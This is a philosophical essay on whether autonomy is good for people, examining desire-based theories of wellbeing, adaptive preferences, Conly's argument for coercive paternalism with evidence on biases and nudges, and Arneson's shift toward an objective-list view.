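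However, a person can do something herself without having decided to do it. A manager could find Ruth a quiet room, keep her mornings free and tell her to write about her years on the ward. If she then wrote the book, it would be her novel, and she would have what she wanted. Likewise, a person has to raise children, nurse well or play the piano herself, but someone else can suggest it. The only desires a manager can't satisfy are those that are partly about making the decision oneself. For example, parents who arrange their daughter's marriage may find her a husband she loves, but they can't satisfy her desire to choose him herself.

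So agency-involving desires protect people much more from managers who do things for them than from managers who tell them what to do. They also show that *w* can be misleading, since a woman who says she doesn't care about autonomy may want many things that she can get only by deciding for herself.

### Adapted and implanted desires

If autonomy is good for people only to the extent that they want it, then anyone who makes them want it less also makes it less good for them. In a fable that the philosopher Jon Elster made famous in this debate, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour and stops wanting them. People who have never had any say in their lives may give up wanting one in the same way.

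The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dominated housewife who has learned to take pleasure in small mercies. Hawkins, in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* (2008), adds that the woman believes a wife should obey her husband, is malnourished because the men eat first, and is usually exhausted and often lonely. If her *w* is zero, the desire-based reduction seems to imply that having no say in her own life is not in itself a loss for her, and that the people who taught her to obey made this so.

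We can't discount every desire that people have adjusted to their circumstances, since almost everyone adjusts. A dancer who ruins her knee may set out to become interested in teaching, and that interest should count. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that the fox differs from someone like the dancer because of what he calls covert influence. A covert influence explains why a person has a desire, but only works if she is unaware of the explanation. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he realized that he believed it because he couldn't reach them, whereas the dancer knows why she took up teaching. Colburn avoids saying that every unconscious influence is bad, since hunger and tiredness also give us desires that we didn't deliberately form.

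Suppose Ruth has had a manager for ten years and no longer wants to make her own decisions. If she noticed that she was bad at making them and deliberately learned to let go, she is like the dancer. If she stopped wanting to decide because it was painful to want something she couldn't have, and tells herself that decisions are boring anyway, she is more like the fox. She could be equally content in either case, and an outsider might not be able to tell the two cases apart.

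Someone could also change her desires directly. In a case Heathwood discusses, an eccentric billionaire offers you a new life in a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want to meet and a career that doesn't interest you. You can never go back. But he will also give you a drug that gradually makes you want all of this and stop missing your old life. The new life will satisfy far more of your desires than the old one would have. Simple versions of the theory imply that you would be better off accepting, though Heathwood suspects that few people with decent lives would even consider it.

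The drug would be very useful to Ruth's manager. Suppose again that her *w* is 7, and that frustrated desires count against her. She gets 5 on her own and only 1 with the manager. If he gives her the drug, which removes her desire to decide for herself, she gets 8 with him, more than she would have had on her own. If frustrated desires don't count, she still does better on her own, by 10 to 8. But the manager could reverse this by also giving her a passion for crosswords with a strength of 4 and plenty of them to solve.

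One way to avoid this result is to ask which life the person prefers as she is now. Ruth, who values her independence, would rather not become someone who has stopped valuing it. But a case in Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* shows that present preferences can't be the whole answer. Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and come to love banking. On a scale where 0 is the worst life he can imagine for himself and 1 is the best, he now gives the artist's life 0.8 and the banker's life 0.3. After the change, he would give the banker's life 1. If we go by his present view, we will judge a happy banker by values he has given up, but if we go by his later view, we ignore his present interest in what sort of person he becomes. Voorhoeve concludes that we should look for a different measure of welfare, perhaps a list of goods that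 people with many different outlooks can recognize.

### Autonomy as a condition on desires

We could instead say that getting what one wants is good only if the desire is really one's own. The philosopher L. W. Sumner takes a similar approach, although he thinks welfare consists in happiness, not the satisfaction of desires. On his view, a person's happiness with her life counts toward her welfare only if it is informed and she holds the values behind it autonomously.

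Sumner draws on a test by John Christman to decide which values are autonomous. A value passes if the person would not have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to how she was acquiring it, under conditions that let her reflect. Hawkins gives an example from Deepa Mehta's film *Water*, about Hindu widows in the 1930s who must live in poverty and beg. One of them accepts this as a religious duty until a young man tells her that families invented the rules to save money on feeding widows. By the end of the film she is helping a seven-year-old widow escape.

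A condition of this sort works differently from a desire for autonomy. If autonomy is one of the things Ruth wants, losing it lowers her total by *w* but doesn't change the value of her career and health. But suppose her manager implanted her desires for career success and health. If only autonomous desires count, she gets nothing from satisfying them, and her total falls from 8 to 0 even though she is content. If those desires are autonomous but she has no wish to decide for herself, she gets the full 8 even when a manager makes every decision for her.

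So the condition restores only part of what it takes to direct one's life by one's own values and decisions. It requires that a person's values be her own, but not that she make her own decisions. Hawkins notes that a person can authentically value even subservience and obedience, and if she does, a life of obedience can satisfy the condition.

Sumner's condition also gives autonomy a role that is hard to classify as either instrumental or a constituent of wellbeing. Having autonomous desires isn't good in its own right, since someone whose autonomous desires all go unsatisfied gains nothing from their being autonomous. But it isn't just a means either, because an implanted desire for health and an autonomous one may lead to the same healthy life, and only the person with the autonomous desire benefits from having what she wants. Anyone who accepts the condition should therefore reject the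 claim that autonomy has only instrumental value.

Desire theorists may wonder how they can justify the condition. If people benefit from getting what they want because they want it, it is unclear why the history of the desire should matter. The best answer is probably that the theory was always meant to respect the person's own point of view, and a desire that someone else put there isn't part of that point of view. This answer fits the case of the manager's pill better than it fits ordinary upbringing, which gives all of us values we didn't choose.

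Hawkins argues that the test fails when values come from upbringing. In one version of the story, the housewife had loving parents who sent her to a strict school for obedient girls and kept her away from people with other views. We would expect a child who saw what was happening to resist, but only because we already distrust one-sided teaching, and a child who trusts her parents has no reason to share that distrust. She might not have resisted even after careful reflection, in which case her values pass the test. Hawkins also changes the story so that the parents use no oppressive methods, and their daughter learns to value obedience simply because they do. Her values may now be as authentic as anyone's, but they still seem to make her life worse. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's definition of authenticity leads him to an extreme form of subjectivism. That would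 be an awkward result for a condition meant to correct people's judgments about their own lives.

Defenders of actual desires leave out this condition. Heathwood gives the example of a man who watches infomercials late at night until he wants nothing more than a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair. Usually the man will stop wanting it once it arrives, and then he gets no benefit, because in this version of the theory a desire has to last until its object arrives. Or he may still want it but have spent money he needed for other things, so buying it was bad for him overall. If he can afford it and goes on liking it, Heathwood thinks it is good for him, wherever the desire came from. Heathwood thinks the complaint that the man doesn't "really" want it can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of his others.

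The housewife also has many other desires. She wants food, rest and company, and her obedience frustrates all of these. An actual-desire theorist can therefore say that her life is going badly without asking where her belief in obedience came from. He can also say that she would be better off leaving, if she would come to want what she found elsewhere and would get it. But if he counts her future desires in favor of leaving, he must also count the future desires of someone who takes the billionaire's drug, and the same reasoning then supports taking it.

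Heathwood also suggests that a desire should count only if the person finds its object genuinely appealing, which would exclude some implanted desires. Parfit imagined giving someone a lifetime's supply of an addictive drug that made him wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Few people would accept the offer, although it would satisfy a very strong desire every day. The addict, Heathwood suggests, is only disposed to seek the drug and doesn't find it genuinely appealing. *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* defends a similar view, on which a desire counts if and because something about its object attracts the person. This deals with the addict, but a sufficiently good complacency drug would make the billionaire's new city genuinely attractive. The actual-desire theorist then has to accept that moving there would be good for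 you, or at least that nothing about the origin of your new desires makes it less good.

### The adviser who knows better

Under the economist John Harsanyi's principle of "preference autonomy," the ultimate criterion of what is good for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences." Despite its name, the principle doesn't require anyone to let Ruth make her own decisions. A manager who studied her preferences and decided everything for her could follow it, as long as he counted her desire to decide for herself among those preferences.

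The principle does give her some protection if her actual desires are what count. The manager may know better than she does how to get what she wants, and may occasionally know better what she wants. But he can't override a desire by claiming that she *would* want something else. Informed-desire theorists give up this protection. Even if Ruth is right that she wants to decide for herself, an adviser can answer that she wouldn't want to if she knew what he knows. If he is right, on this theory she loses nothing good in itself when he takes over. Arneson once identified welfare with satisfying the self-regarding preferences a person would have after ideal deliberation, but later moved to an objective-list theory.

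Better information can also lead someone to want autonomy. A person who has always had a manager may not know what it is like to run her own life, and might want to if she did. An informed-desire theorist would then say that autonomy is good for her even though she doesn't want it now. So on this theory autonomy is good only for people who would want it if they were better informed, and asking people what they want now isn't enough to identify them.

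But giving people what their informed selves would want can go wrong. James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he knew enough about food, but that giving him some now still wouldn't benefit him. A woman who has never made a decision might benefit just as little from sudden independence. To avoid this problem, Railton and others ask what the informed person would want for her actual, uninformed self. The informed Griffin could then advise against the caviar, and the informed woman might recommend starting with small decisions.

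Heathwood notes that this adviser might despise our ignorance and wish us ill. If we stipulate that he wants only what is good for us, the account becomes circular, because we are then saying that what is good for a person is whatever someone who wants what is good for her would want for her. That doesn't help a manager who is trying to find out what he should aim at.

Full information may not make someone a good judge of her own life. Hawkins discusses Celie, the heroine of Alice Walker's novel *The Color Purple*, whose husband beats her and tells her for years that she is stupid and ugly. With full information, Celie would know that she is intelligent and could manage on her own. Yet people with many achievements can still feel worthless, and if Celie did too, her fully informed self might think that a better life was too good for her. We could require the adviser to have healthy self-esteem,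 but Hawkins doubts that we can say how much is healthy without already having views about which choices are good for people.

These problems weaken the case for letting an adviser overrule Ruth. No real adviser has full information, and Ruth can't check an adviser's claim that "you would agree with me if you knew everything." But these problems don't restore the protection Ruth loses under the informed-desire theory, because if people can be wrong about what they want at the most basic level, someone else may sometimes be right about it.

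### Someone who doesn't care

Suppose Joan has never minded who makes her decisions. Her husband chooses where they live, how they spend their money and whom they see. He is kind and chooses well, and Joan is healthy and has plenty of friends. Nobody drugged her or taught her to be obedient. Is she missing something that would make her life better?

The desire theorist says autonomy does Joan no good, since her *w* is zero. Heathwood thinks that when we imagine a strange person with no interest in knowledge or friendship, it is at least as plausible that knowledge and friendship do her no good as that they do. Autonomy is, if anything, an easier case for him, because most of us know somebody a little like Joan, while someone with no interest in friendship is hard to imagine.

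We should check that Joan really doesn't care. She may be happy for her husband to choose the house and the pension and still want to choose her own friends or bring up her children in her own way. Complete indifference would be much stranger. Voorhoeve describes a person who doesn't care which values and aims he has. Such a person couldn't be committed to a cause or a friend as most people are, because being committed to someone includes wanting to go on caring about her. If Joan loves her children, she would object to her husband setting out to make her stop loving them, even if he did it painlessly.

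She may also have to decide more than she thinks. Rosati (2006) points out in *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* that nobody has the time or money to satisfy all her preferences, so people have to rank them. Joan's husband can follow a ranking she already has. But if she hasn't settled whether she cares more about travel or about living near her sister, he can't settle it for her just by consulting her desires. Rosati also suggests that autonomous agents want to remain autonomous, and finds a similar idea in Mill's remark that a discontented Socrates wouldn't agree to become a happy fool. If this is right, few people have a *w* of exactly zero.

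Hawkins distinguishes two views. Some people think that a thing can be good for someone who is completely unable to appreciate it. Others think only that the housewife would appreciate a freer life if she were living it, even though nothing we could tell her now would persuade her. The second view still makes what is good for her depend on what she can appreciate. If Joan would come to love making her own decisions after a year or two of practice, it seems reasonable to say that she is missing something. We would have to explain why this doesn't also apply to the billionaire's offer, but one difference is that Joan would come to like autonomy without being drugged.

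Now suppose that Joan has lived alone for five years, made her own decisions competently, and found that she didn't care about making them. Someone who thinks autonomy is good for everyone must say that her life now lacks a good she knows well and doesn't want. Many objective-list theorists accept this, though it is hard to see what they could say to convince Joan. Anyone who holds the endorsement constraint has to reject that conclusion, because the constraint is the claim that nothing improves a person's life in itself unless she has some positive attitude to it.

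## Do errors in reasoning justify coercion for a person's own good?

Joan doesn't mind her husband making her decisions, but most people would. Conly argues that the law should sometimes overrule them anyway, to help them get what they themselves want. If Ruth wants to be healthy and comfortably retired at seventy but smokes and saves nothing, Conly would take some of those choices away from her because they defeat her own goals.

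### Antifreeze, cigarettes and savings

The argument has four steps:

1. The usual reason for leaving adults to make their own choices is that they reason well about how to reach their own ends.
2. In fact they often reason badly about this, in ways that psychologists can predict.
3. Education and gentle steering still leave many people to suffer serious harm from their errors.
4. So the law may remove an option when the benefits of removing it exceed the costs, including the psychological costs.

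Conly begins with a case in which almost everyone accepts force. A man is about to drink antifreeze, which he has mistaken for a sports drink, and he refuses to believe you when you tell him what it is. Conly would pull his arm away from his mouth, even though he will probably be indignant, because he doesn't want to poison himself and is about to do so only by mistake. She thinks many ordinary situations are essentially the same.

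Prescription drug laws extend her argument. A patient may have read everything he can find about his symptoms, but he still needs a doctor's approval to buy many medicines. This requirement is based on the assumption that he is likely to misjudge the information he has, not that he lacks information. Few people campaign to change it.

Smokers are in a similar position, according to Conly. Nearly all of them have heard that smoking kills, but they don't fully grasp the danger. They give too little weight to the distant future, or reason that ten more years of smoking will do no harm because the first ten cigarettes did none, or conclude that smoking can't be very dangerous since they do it themselves. Conly thinks they smoke because they fail to grasp how harm builds up slowly, not because their will is weak, since even the keenest smoker would refrain if he knew that this particular cigarette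 would kill him at the last puff.

Conly's savings case relies on a simpler error. Almost everyone wants to stop working eventually and live decently afterwards. Yet employees tend to stay in a pension plan when their company enrolls them automatically, and tend not to join when they have to sign up, however easy that is. Conly blames procrastination, saying that these employees have nothing against the plan and just don't get around to joining it.

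The comparison with antifreeze works better for savings than for cigarettes. Antifreeze gives the man nothing he wants, so once he accepts the facts he has no reason to drink it. A cigarette gives a smoker some pleasure, and even if he fully grasped the danger, he might think the pleasure worth it. The argument therefore needs evidence that most smokers wouldn't think so.

The first step is also open to doubt. Darwall defends a claim to decide for oneself that doesn't depend on choosing well, so evidence of bad choices can't refute it. Conly responds that the law already burdens people for the sake of others, and that a burden should be easier to justify when the person who bears it also benefits. She borrows an example from the philosopher Judith Thomson, in which a surgeon may cut off an unconscious woman's leg to save her life, but may not cut off a stranger's leg to save the woman. But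 Conly grants that most people, including Thomson, think the surgeon may not operate if the woman is awake and refuses. Darwall's claim is about people who refuse, so the example doesn't count against it.

Conly also denies that such coercion is insulting. It isn't an insult to assume that an ordinary person can't do quantum mechanics, and everyone makes the reasoning errors she has in mind, so in her view they give no group the right to rule others. *Against Paternalism*, an essay published by libertarianism.org, answers that respecting someone's agency is different from looking after their welfare. A friend who throws away your cigarettes while you protest may be helping you quit, as you have said you want to, but he isn't respecting you. This seems right about the friend, and it is hard to see why a legislature would be different. So the four steps mainly challenge people who defend free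 choice on the ground that it gets people what they want.

### Why not teach people, or nudge them?

Conly thinks that education fails for reasons that better teaching wouldn't remove. Adults don't have to attend classes on their own biases, and making them attend would itself be coercive. Those who did learn about biases often wouldn't know when one was affecting them, because people can feel certain of something merely because it is familiar or because those around them believe it. They also can't give up the mental shortcuts that lead to these errors, because the shortcuts are often useful. If Fred eats a red mushroom and collapses, other people are wise to avoid red mushrooms without doing further research. Experience can teach people, but sometimes too late, as when a smoker gets lung cancer or a woman retires with no savings.

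A nudge presents a choice in a way that steers people toward one option without removing the others. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in *Nudge* (2008). A cafeteria might put fruit at eye level and pork rinds on the bottom shelf, so that most people take the fruit but anyone can still have the pork rinds. Conly objects that nudges exploit people's irrationality, so nudging people respects their reasoning no more than a ban does. Nudges also leave the harmful option available to those who want it most, who may include people it suits badly, such as someone with a bad heart who craves salt and fat.

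Whether a ban does better than a nudge depends on how many people each one affects and how much they gain or lose. Suppose a town has 100 smokers. Eighty of them would each gain 5 units of wellbeing by quitting, and the other 20 enjoy smoking so much that they would each lose 8. Nudges get 30 of the 80 to quit and leave the contented smokers alone, for a gain of 150. If everyone obeyed a ban, the 80 would gain 400 and the 20 would lose 160, for a net gain of 240, which is better than nudging. But if resentment of the ban also lowered each of the 100 smokers' wellbeing by 1 unit, the net gain would fall to 140, and the town should stick to nudges.

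### The conditions for a justified law

Conly sets four conditions that a paternalistic law must meet:

- It must stop people from doing something that conflicts with their own long-term ends.
- It must work, both in reducing the activity and in achieving the further end. A ban on cupcakes to reduce obesity would be pointless if people ate layer cake instead.
- Its benefits must exceed its costs, both material and psychological.
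- It must be the most efficient way to achieve the end. Gentler methods don't automatically win, since some people might prefer a ban to constant hectoring.

New York City's ban on trans fats in restaurants, which began in 2008, easily meets Conly's criteria. Most people want a healthy heart, and nobody particularly likes trans fats, because other fats can replace them in pastry. The city first asked restaurants to stop using them for a year, with no overall effect, but the ban cut the share of restaurants using them from 50% to under 2%. Later evidence also supports Conly. In 2017, Eric Brandt and colleagues reported that hospital admissions for heart attacks and strokes had fallen by an additional 6.2% in New York counties that restricted trans fats, compared with counties that didn't.

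She rejected another New York proposal, which would have stopped people from buying soda with food stamps. She argued that people love soda, that they could easily buy it with other money, and that the rule would have sent an insulting message about the poor. She also opposes interfering with people's marriages and careers, because nobody can predict well enough which ones will succeed, and she points out that J. K. Rowling received twelve rejection slips.

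According to Gründel's (2014) review of her book, Conly would ban the production of cigarettes rather than smoking itself, because it would be unjust to punish people for undermining their own goals. Gerald Dworkin replies that this only shifts the problem to manufacturers, who could go to jail for selling people something they want, on the ground that their customers are bad at making decisions.

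The first condition makes this a form of means paternalism. Conly can't understand why anyone enjoys collecting license plates, but she wouldn't stop them. The four steps don't imply that autonomy has no value in itself. If Ruth wants to run her own life for its own sake, any control a law takes from her counts as a cost under the third condition. Hedonists and objective-list theorists could use the same argument, but they would measure that cost differently and so disagree about which laws meet the conditions.

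### How well the biases hold up

Around the time Conly's book came out, psychologists were learning that repeating many of their famous experiments didn't produce the same results. The best-known failures involve priming, such as an experiment in which students supposedly walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Conly's argument doesn't rely on priming research, and some of the findings it does use have replicated much more reliably.

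One such error is framing, the tendency to judge the same option differently when it is described differently. For instance, patients like a treatment more when told its chance of success than when told its chance of failure. In 2014 Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people and found a clear framing effect. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues tested about 4,000 people in 19 countries on the choices between gambles that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had made famous in 1979. Nearly all the original patterns reappeared, though often more weakly.

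A bias can be real and still not explain why people harm themselves. Klein's team also found a strong anchoring effect, in which people's estimates move toward a number they have just seen. Conly uses "anchoring" to describe a smoker who judges the next ten years of smoking by his first ten cigarettes. That is a different inference, and experiments with numbers don't show that smokers make it.

Her evidence on optimism is weaker. Most people say they are less likely than average to get asthma or food poisoning, but in 2011 Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn pointed out that these answers may not be biased. If a disease affects 5 people in 100, nearly all of them from families with a history of it, most people are at below-average risk and are right to say so.

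It is also not obvious that smokers underestimate the danger of smoking. In 1990 the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported a survey that asked Americans how many smokers out of 100 would get lung cancer. The average answer among smokers was about 37, several times higher than the scientific estimates. Smokers may still believe that they themselves will escape lung cancer, as Conly claims, or fail to imagine what it would be like. But these failures are subtler and harder to prove than mistaking antifreeze for a sports drink.

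In her case for smaller restaurant portions, she cites the food researcher Brian Wansink, among others. Cornell University concluded in 2018 that he had committed academic misconduct, but the main claim doesn't depend on his work. In 2015 Gareth Hollands and colleagues reviewed dozens of experiments and found that people consistently eat more when they are given more.

### What education and nudges have achieved

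When Conly argued that education and taxes weren't effective enough, about 20% of American adults and about 20% of high school students smoked. By 2022 fewer than 12% of adults did. By 2023 fewer than 2% of high school students smoked cigarettes, though about one in ten used e-cigarettes. The United States had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 but hadn't banned cigarettes. More than 25 million American adults still smoked, so there was still a lot of harm to prevent, but much less than the earlier figures suggested would remain without a ban.

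The effectiveness of nudges is more disputed. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 results from over 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. If half of a group would have picked the better option anyway, a nudge of that size would raise the share to about two thirds. But journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect, so an average of published results is probably too high. Mertens's team acknowledged this problem but thought it was moderate. Later that year Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for publication bias and got an average of only 0.04, which was compatible with no effect. A nudge of that size would raise the share from 50% to about 52%. They added that the results varied a great deal, so some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't.

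We can avoid much of the problem by looking at trials that didn't have to be accepted by a journal. In 2022 Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos analyzed all 126 trials run by two organizations that test nudges for American governments. The trials covered 23 million people, and on average the nudges raised the share who did the desired thing by 1.4 percentage points. The average in the academic journals they examined was 8.7 points. So nudges seem to work, but not nearly as well as most people thought when Conly was writing.

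This supports the third step of her argument, because weak nudges leave most of the harm in place. But it may weaken the second step, because part of the evidence that people choose irrationally was that trivial changes in presentation swing their decisions. If most of these changes hardly affect anyone, people's decisions may be steadier than that evidence suggested.

Defaults are among the more powerful nudges, but even they have done less than hoped. In 2024 James Choi and colleagues studied nine American pension plans and found that automatic enrollment raised savings by only 0.6% of income in the long run, after accounting for the many people who change jobs and cash out their savings. A law that made people save and kept them from cashing out would probably do more. The case for forcing people to save has therefore grown stronger since 2013, though the case for banning cigarettes has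 weakened.

### Liberty as one good among others

Dworkin's main objection concerns the third condition. Conly allows that people value liberty for its own sake, but he complains that she treats it as one more good to trade against health and money. Like Mill, he thinks that deciding how to live is central to the worth of a human life. He also rejects her assumption that the only proper response to something valuable is to promote it, or bring about as much of it as possible. We can instead honor a value by refusing to violate it, even when violating it would produce more of it overall. For example, someone who honors honesty won't tell one lie to prevent five others.

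Conly argues that taking away some of a person's liberty can leave them with more in the end, since addiction, bankruptcy and poverty in old age also restrict people. Dworkin answers that few of Conly's examples work this way. If the state stops Ruth from drinking soda, she may gain health or extra years, but the state has promoted her health, not her liberty. If the state could restrict people's liberty only to increase it, far fewer laws would be permissible.

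A better reply is that hardly anyone honors liberty without exception. Most people accept seat belt laws for drivers' own good, and Dworkin too allows some paternalism when it fits a certain ideal of the person. But he can explain why competent patients may refuse any treatment, even though some are surely mistaken. Conly can support this right only if it does more good than harm. In reply to critics, she said that medicine should probably be more paternalistic in some respects, provided it serves the patient's own goals.

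Dworkin also lists people who put other ends above their health: cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, pregnant women who risk death for the chance of a healthy baby, physicians who risk their lives to prove a hypothesis, and Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions. The first condition seems to protect all of them, because they are pursuing their own ends effectively. But they are hard to tell apart from people who are making an error.

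Conly discusses a Jehovah's Witness who has opposed medical help for years and now asks for it. It is hard to tell whether he has lost his nerve or changed his mind. She would treat him because she thinks policy should be cautious and a man who recovers can still correct a mistake. This is sensible when he is asking for help. But if he were refusing it, the same caution might favor treating him by force, since he can't correct a mistake once he is dead.

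### Who decides what matters more?

The bioethicist Jonathan Pugh thinks that Conly tacitly relies on an ideal of the good life. Even if the state takes its list of ends from the people it governs, it may still decide how much each end counts. If Ruth values both health and pleasure, a law that stops her from smoking treats her health as more important. The law may therefore promote someone else's ideal of a good life, even though she values everything in it. Pugh accepts that coercion may be warranted when people endanger their health only because of a cognitive error, but he warns against defining "error" so that ranking pleasure above health always counts as one.

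Conly replies that she accepts people's rankings as they are. She doesn't want to restrict drinking in general, because many people care more about alcohol than about the harm it usually does them. She wouldn't ban fried food either. She would limit portions because she thinks people are just as happy with smaller ones, and anyone who isn't can go back for more. She opposes cigarettes, pointing to how much people spend on trying to quit, but says she would withdraw her opposition if people really preferred to smoke. Survey evidence mostly supports her. In 2004 Geoffrey Fong and colleagues reported that about 90% of smokers in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia would not start smoking if they had their lives over again.

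This is a good reply for the 90%, but it doesn't apply to the rest. In the town with 100 smokers, each of the 20 contented ones loses 8 units under the ban. They have made no mistake, and the ban doesn't help them get what they want. It makes them worse off to benefit their neighbors. That may be justified, since many laws burden some people for the sake of others, but the antifreeze case can't justify it, because the man with the antifreeze is the one who benefits.

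Gründel objects that Conly never properly defines rationality. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed that addicts may be choosing rationally, given how much more they care about the present than the future. Conly says many people give the future too little weight, but Gründel notes that she doesn't say how much would be right. A means paternalist may correct Ruth's impatience if it is a reasoning error, but if it is part of what she wants, correcting it changes her ends.

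Conly answers a similar worry with the example of a driver who finds his seat belt irritating. He doesn't have to care about a future self to have a reason to wear it, because even now he wants to get home safely more than he wants to be comfortable. If he leaves it off, he is just miscalculating. That seems right about the driver, whose trip may last only half an hour, but it is less convincing about a twenty-year-old smoker who doesn't much care what happens to her at seventy.

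Even when people share an end, the law may not be right to serve it. Conly counts looking more conventionally attractive among the benefits of smaller portions, since many overweight people are ashamed of their size and overweight women earn less. Gründel worries that this approach could write questionable social norms into law. A means paternalist has trouble avoiding this, because she is committed to not judging any of people's ends to be bad.

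### What a planner would have to know

In a 2009 article and their book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), the economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman doubt that policymakers could learn enough to correct people's choices. Suppose Ruth resolves every morning to skip dessert and eats it every evening. Her preferences conflict, but that doesn't show which one is her true preference. Paternalists tend to favor the morning one, yet she may forget in the morning how much she enjoys dessert.

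Even if a planner knew what Ruth truly preferred, he would still have to find out how large her bias is, what she already does to correct it, and how it interacts with her other biases. Biases can cancel each other out. If a smoker overestimates her risk of lung cancer and also cares too little about the future, correcting only her estimate of the risk could lead her to smoke more. People may also stop trying to correct their own biases once a law does it for them. And a law usually treats people alike even though they differ.

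Conly's best answer is that the planner can be the same person at a calmer time. Someone who writes her shopping list at home chooses better than she would when hungry at the bakery counter. She can't force her later self to follow the list, but a legislature can make rules that bind everyone, including its own members. This is a good reason to make decisions away from temptation, but it still assumes that the shopper at home has the right preferences.

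*Against Paternalism* recommends letting people restrict their own future choices, but the results of one such scheme fit both sides of the argument. In a study published in 2010, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose whole balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test after six months. Only 11% signed up. Rizzo and Whitman could say that most smokers don't want anyone to stop them, while Conly could say that they wanted to quit but, like the employees without pensions, never got around to signing the form.

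Some laws require much less knowledge than others. A planner can support the trans fat ban knowing nothing about Ruth except that she would like to avoid a heart attack. Soda is harder to judge, and Conly has since said that newer evidence about sugar may show that her original verdict was wrong. She deserves credit for saying so, but it also shows how easily a careful person can misjudge a law's benefits and harms.

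Legislators may not be careful, or even well-meaning. *Against Paternalism* argues that they often serve their own electoral, financial or ideological interests, and that a ban on producing cigarettes would lead to smuggling and eventually to the arrest of smokers. Conly replies that people can misuse any system of law, and that voters can remove bad legislators and change bad laws. But Bhutan banned the sale of tobacco in 2004, and lifted the ban in 2021 after years of trouble with smugglers. Under Conly's own second and third conditions, this counts heavily against the cigarette ban.

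Governments could enforce compulsory saving more easily, since they can take the money directly from people's pay, but they would have to choose a rate, and that choice can go wrong. In the best-known study of automatic enrollment, published by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea in 2001, the company had set the default at 3% of pay in a low-risk fund. Many new employees stayed with it, though few of those who had joined before automatic enrollment had chosen that combination. A rate that suits Ruth may also be too high for a colleague who is paying off a credit card or raising three children. With a low compulsory minimum, governments would need to know less about people's circumstances than with a high one, but it would also do less for people who would otherwise save nothing.

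## Can a person's life be improved against her will?

Conly would let the law overrule Ruth only to help her get what she herself wants. Contrary to what he used to argue, Arneson now thinks people can also be mistaken about what is worth wanting, and that coercion can sometimes make a person's life better even when she chose freely and knew the facts.

### From Mill's ban to an objective list

In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) defended Mill's absolute ban on using power over adults for their own good. Other philosophers had proposed weakening the ban: Gerald Dworkin would allow restrictions that make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life, and Feinberg would allow soft paternalism. Arneson argued that Mill's ban, on its best interpretation, was more appealing than either proposal.

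Arneson writes in *Description of Research*, a summary of his own work, that his later essays "backtrack". By 2005 he thought he had been defending something close to hard antipaternalism, and not very successfully. Hard antipaternalists think nobody may interfere with a competent adult's uncoerced choice if it wrongs no one else, however hasty or confused the choice is.

Arneson's theory of wellbeing changed as well. His doctoral dissertation criticized the political philosopher John Rawls for failing to put an objective account of wellbeing at the center of his theory of justice. In 1989 Arneson instead held an informed-desire theory, so philosophers and officials didn't have to decide which lives were good. By 1999 he had returned to an objective account.

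Xian and Mao (2026), in *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism*, explain why Arneson became dissatisfied with the informed-desire theory. He had hoped that ideal deliberation would correct the desires of people like Sen's housewife, who had learned to expect very little. But an injustice might damage someone so badly that she would endorse her meager desires even after ideal deliberation. The theory implies that she has a good life once she satisfies them, which Arneson came to find unacceptable.

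Arneson was also impressed by Rawls's example of a very talented man whose only desire is to count blades of grass. The informed-desire theory implies that counting grass is the best life for him. Arneson concluded that having the right to run one's life doesn't make one right about how to run it. The theory also needs to exclude desires like Parfit's wish for a stranger to recover, and Arneson couldn't find a way to do this without already knowing what a person's good was. He admits that the objective-list theory doesn't entirely remove this problem, because if achieving one's important aims is on the list, we still have to say which aims count.

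An objective list removes one objection to coercing Ruth, though it doesn't give anyone permission to do so. If her good consists in getting what she would want on full reflection, someone who overrides her fully informed wishes is usually working against her good. But he may be working for it if her good includes friendship and achievement whether or not she wants them.

### Feinberg's personal sovereignty

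Feinberg compared a person's authority over her life to a nation's authority over its territory. He wrote that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". This authority includes decisions that affect her own future. Arneson imagines young people who take up smoking because it suits their image of themselves, although they know that older smokers tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, if their choice is voluntary enough now, it can't be forbidden for the sake of the people they will be at sixty.

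Feinberg's ban on hard paternalism covered only the criminal law, since criminal penalties usually include prison and official condemnation. He accepted taxes meant partly to discourage people from harming themselves, so the state could still tax cigarettes. Arneson asks why a legislature may count the harm people do to themselves as a reason when it sets taxes but must ignore it when it writes the criminal code.

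Arneson's main argument is that any right can be outweighed if respecting it would have bad enough consequences. A right protects some interest, and violations of the same right can damage that interest a great deal or hardly at all. Taking someone's spare shirt button violates her property right but barely harms her. Shooting a man who is falling from a tall building violates his right not to be shot, but may shorten his life by only a second or two. Violations of the right against paternalism vary in the same way, from a seat belt law to a theocracy that dictates nearly every important choice. The harm that paternalism prevents also varies, so in some cases a tiny interference will prevent an enormous loss, and Arneson calls it "fanaticism" to insist on the right in those cases.

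This is a good argument against an absolute right, but it is compatible with a very strong one. Arneson's examples give no reason to reject the view that the state may override Ruth's voluntary choices only to save her from catastrophe. One can reject Feinberg's absolutism without going as far as Arneson, who thinks rights are "spongy all the way through", so that small benefits to enough people could outweigh any of them.

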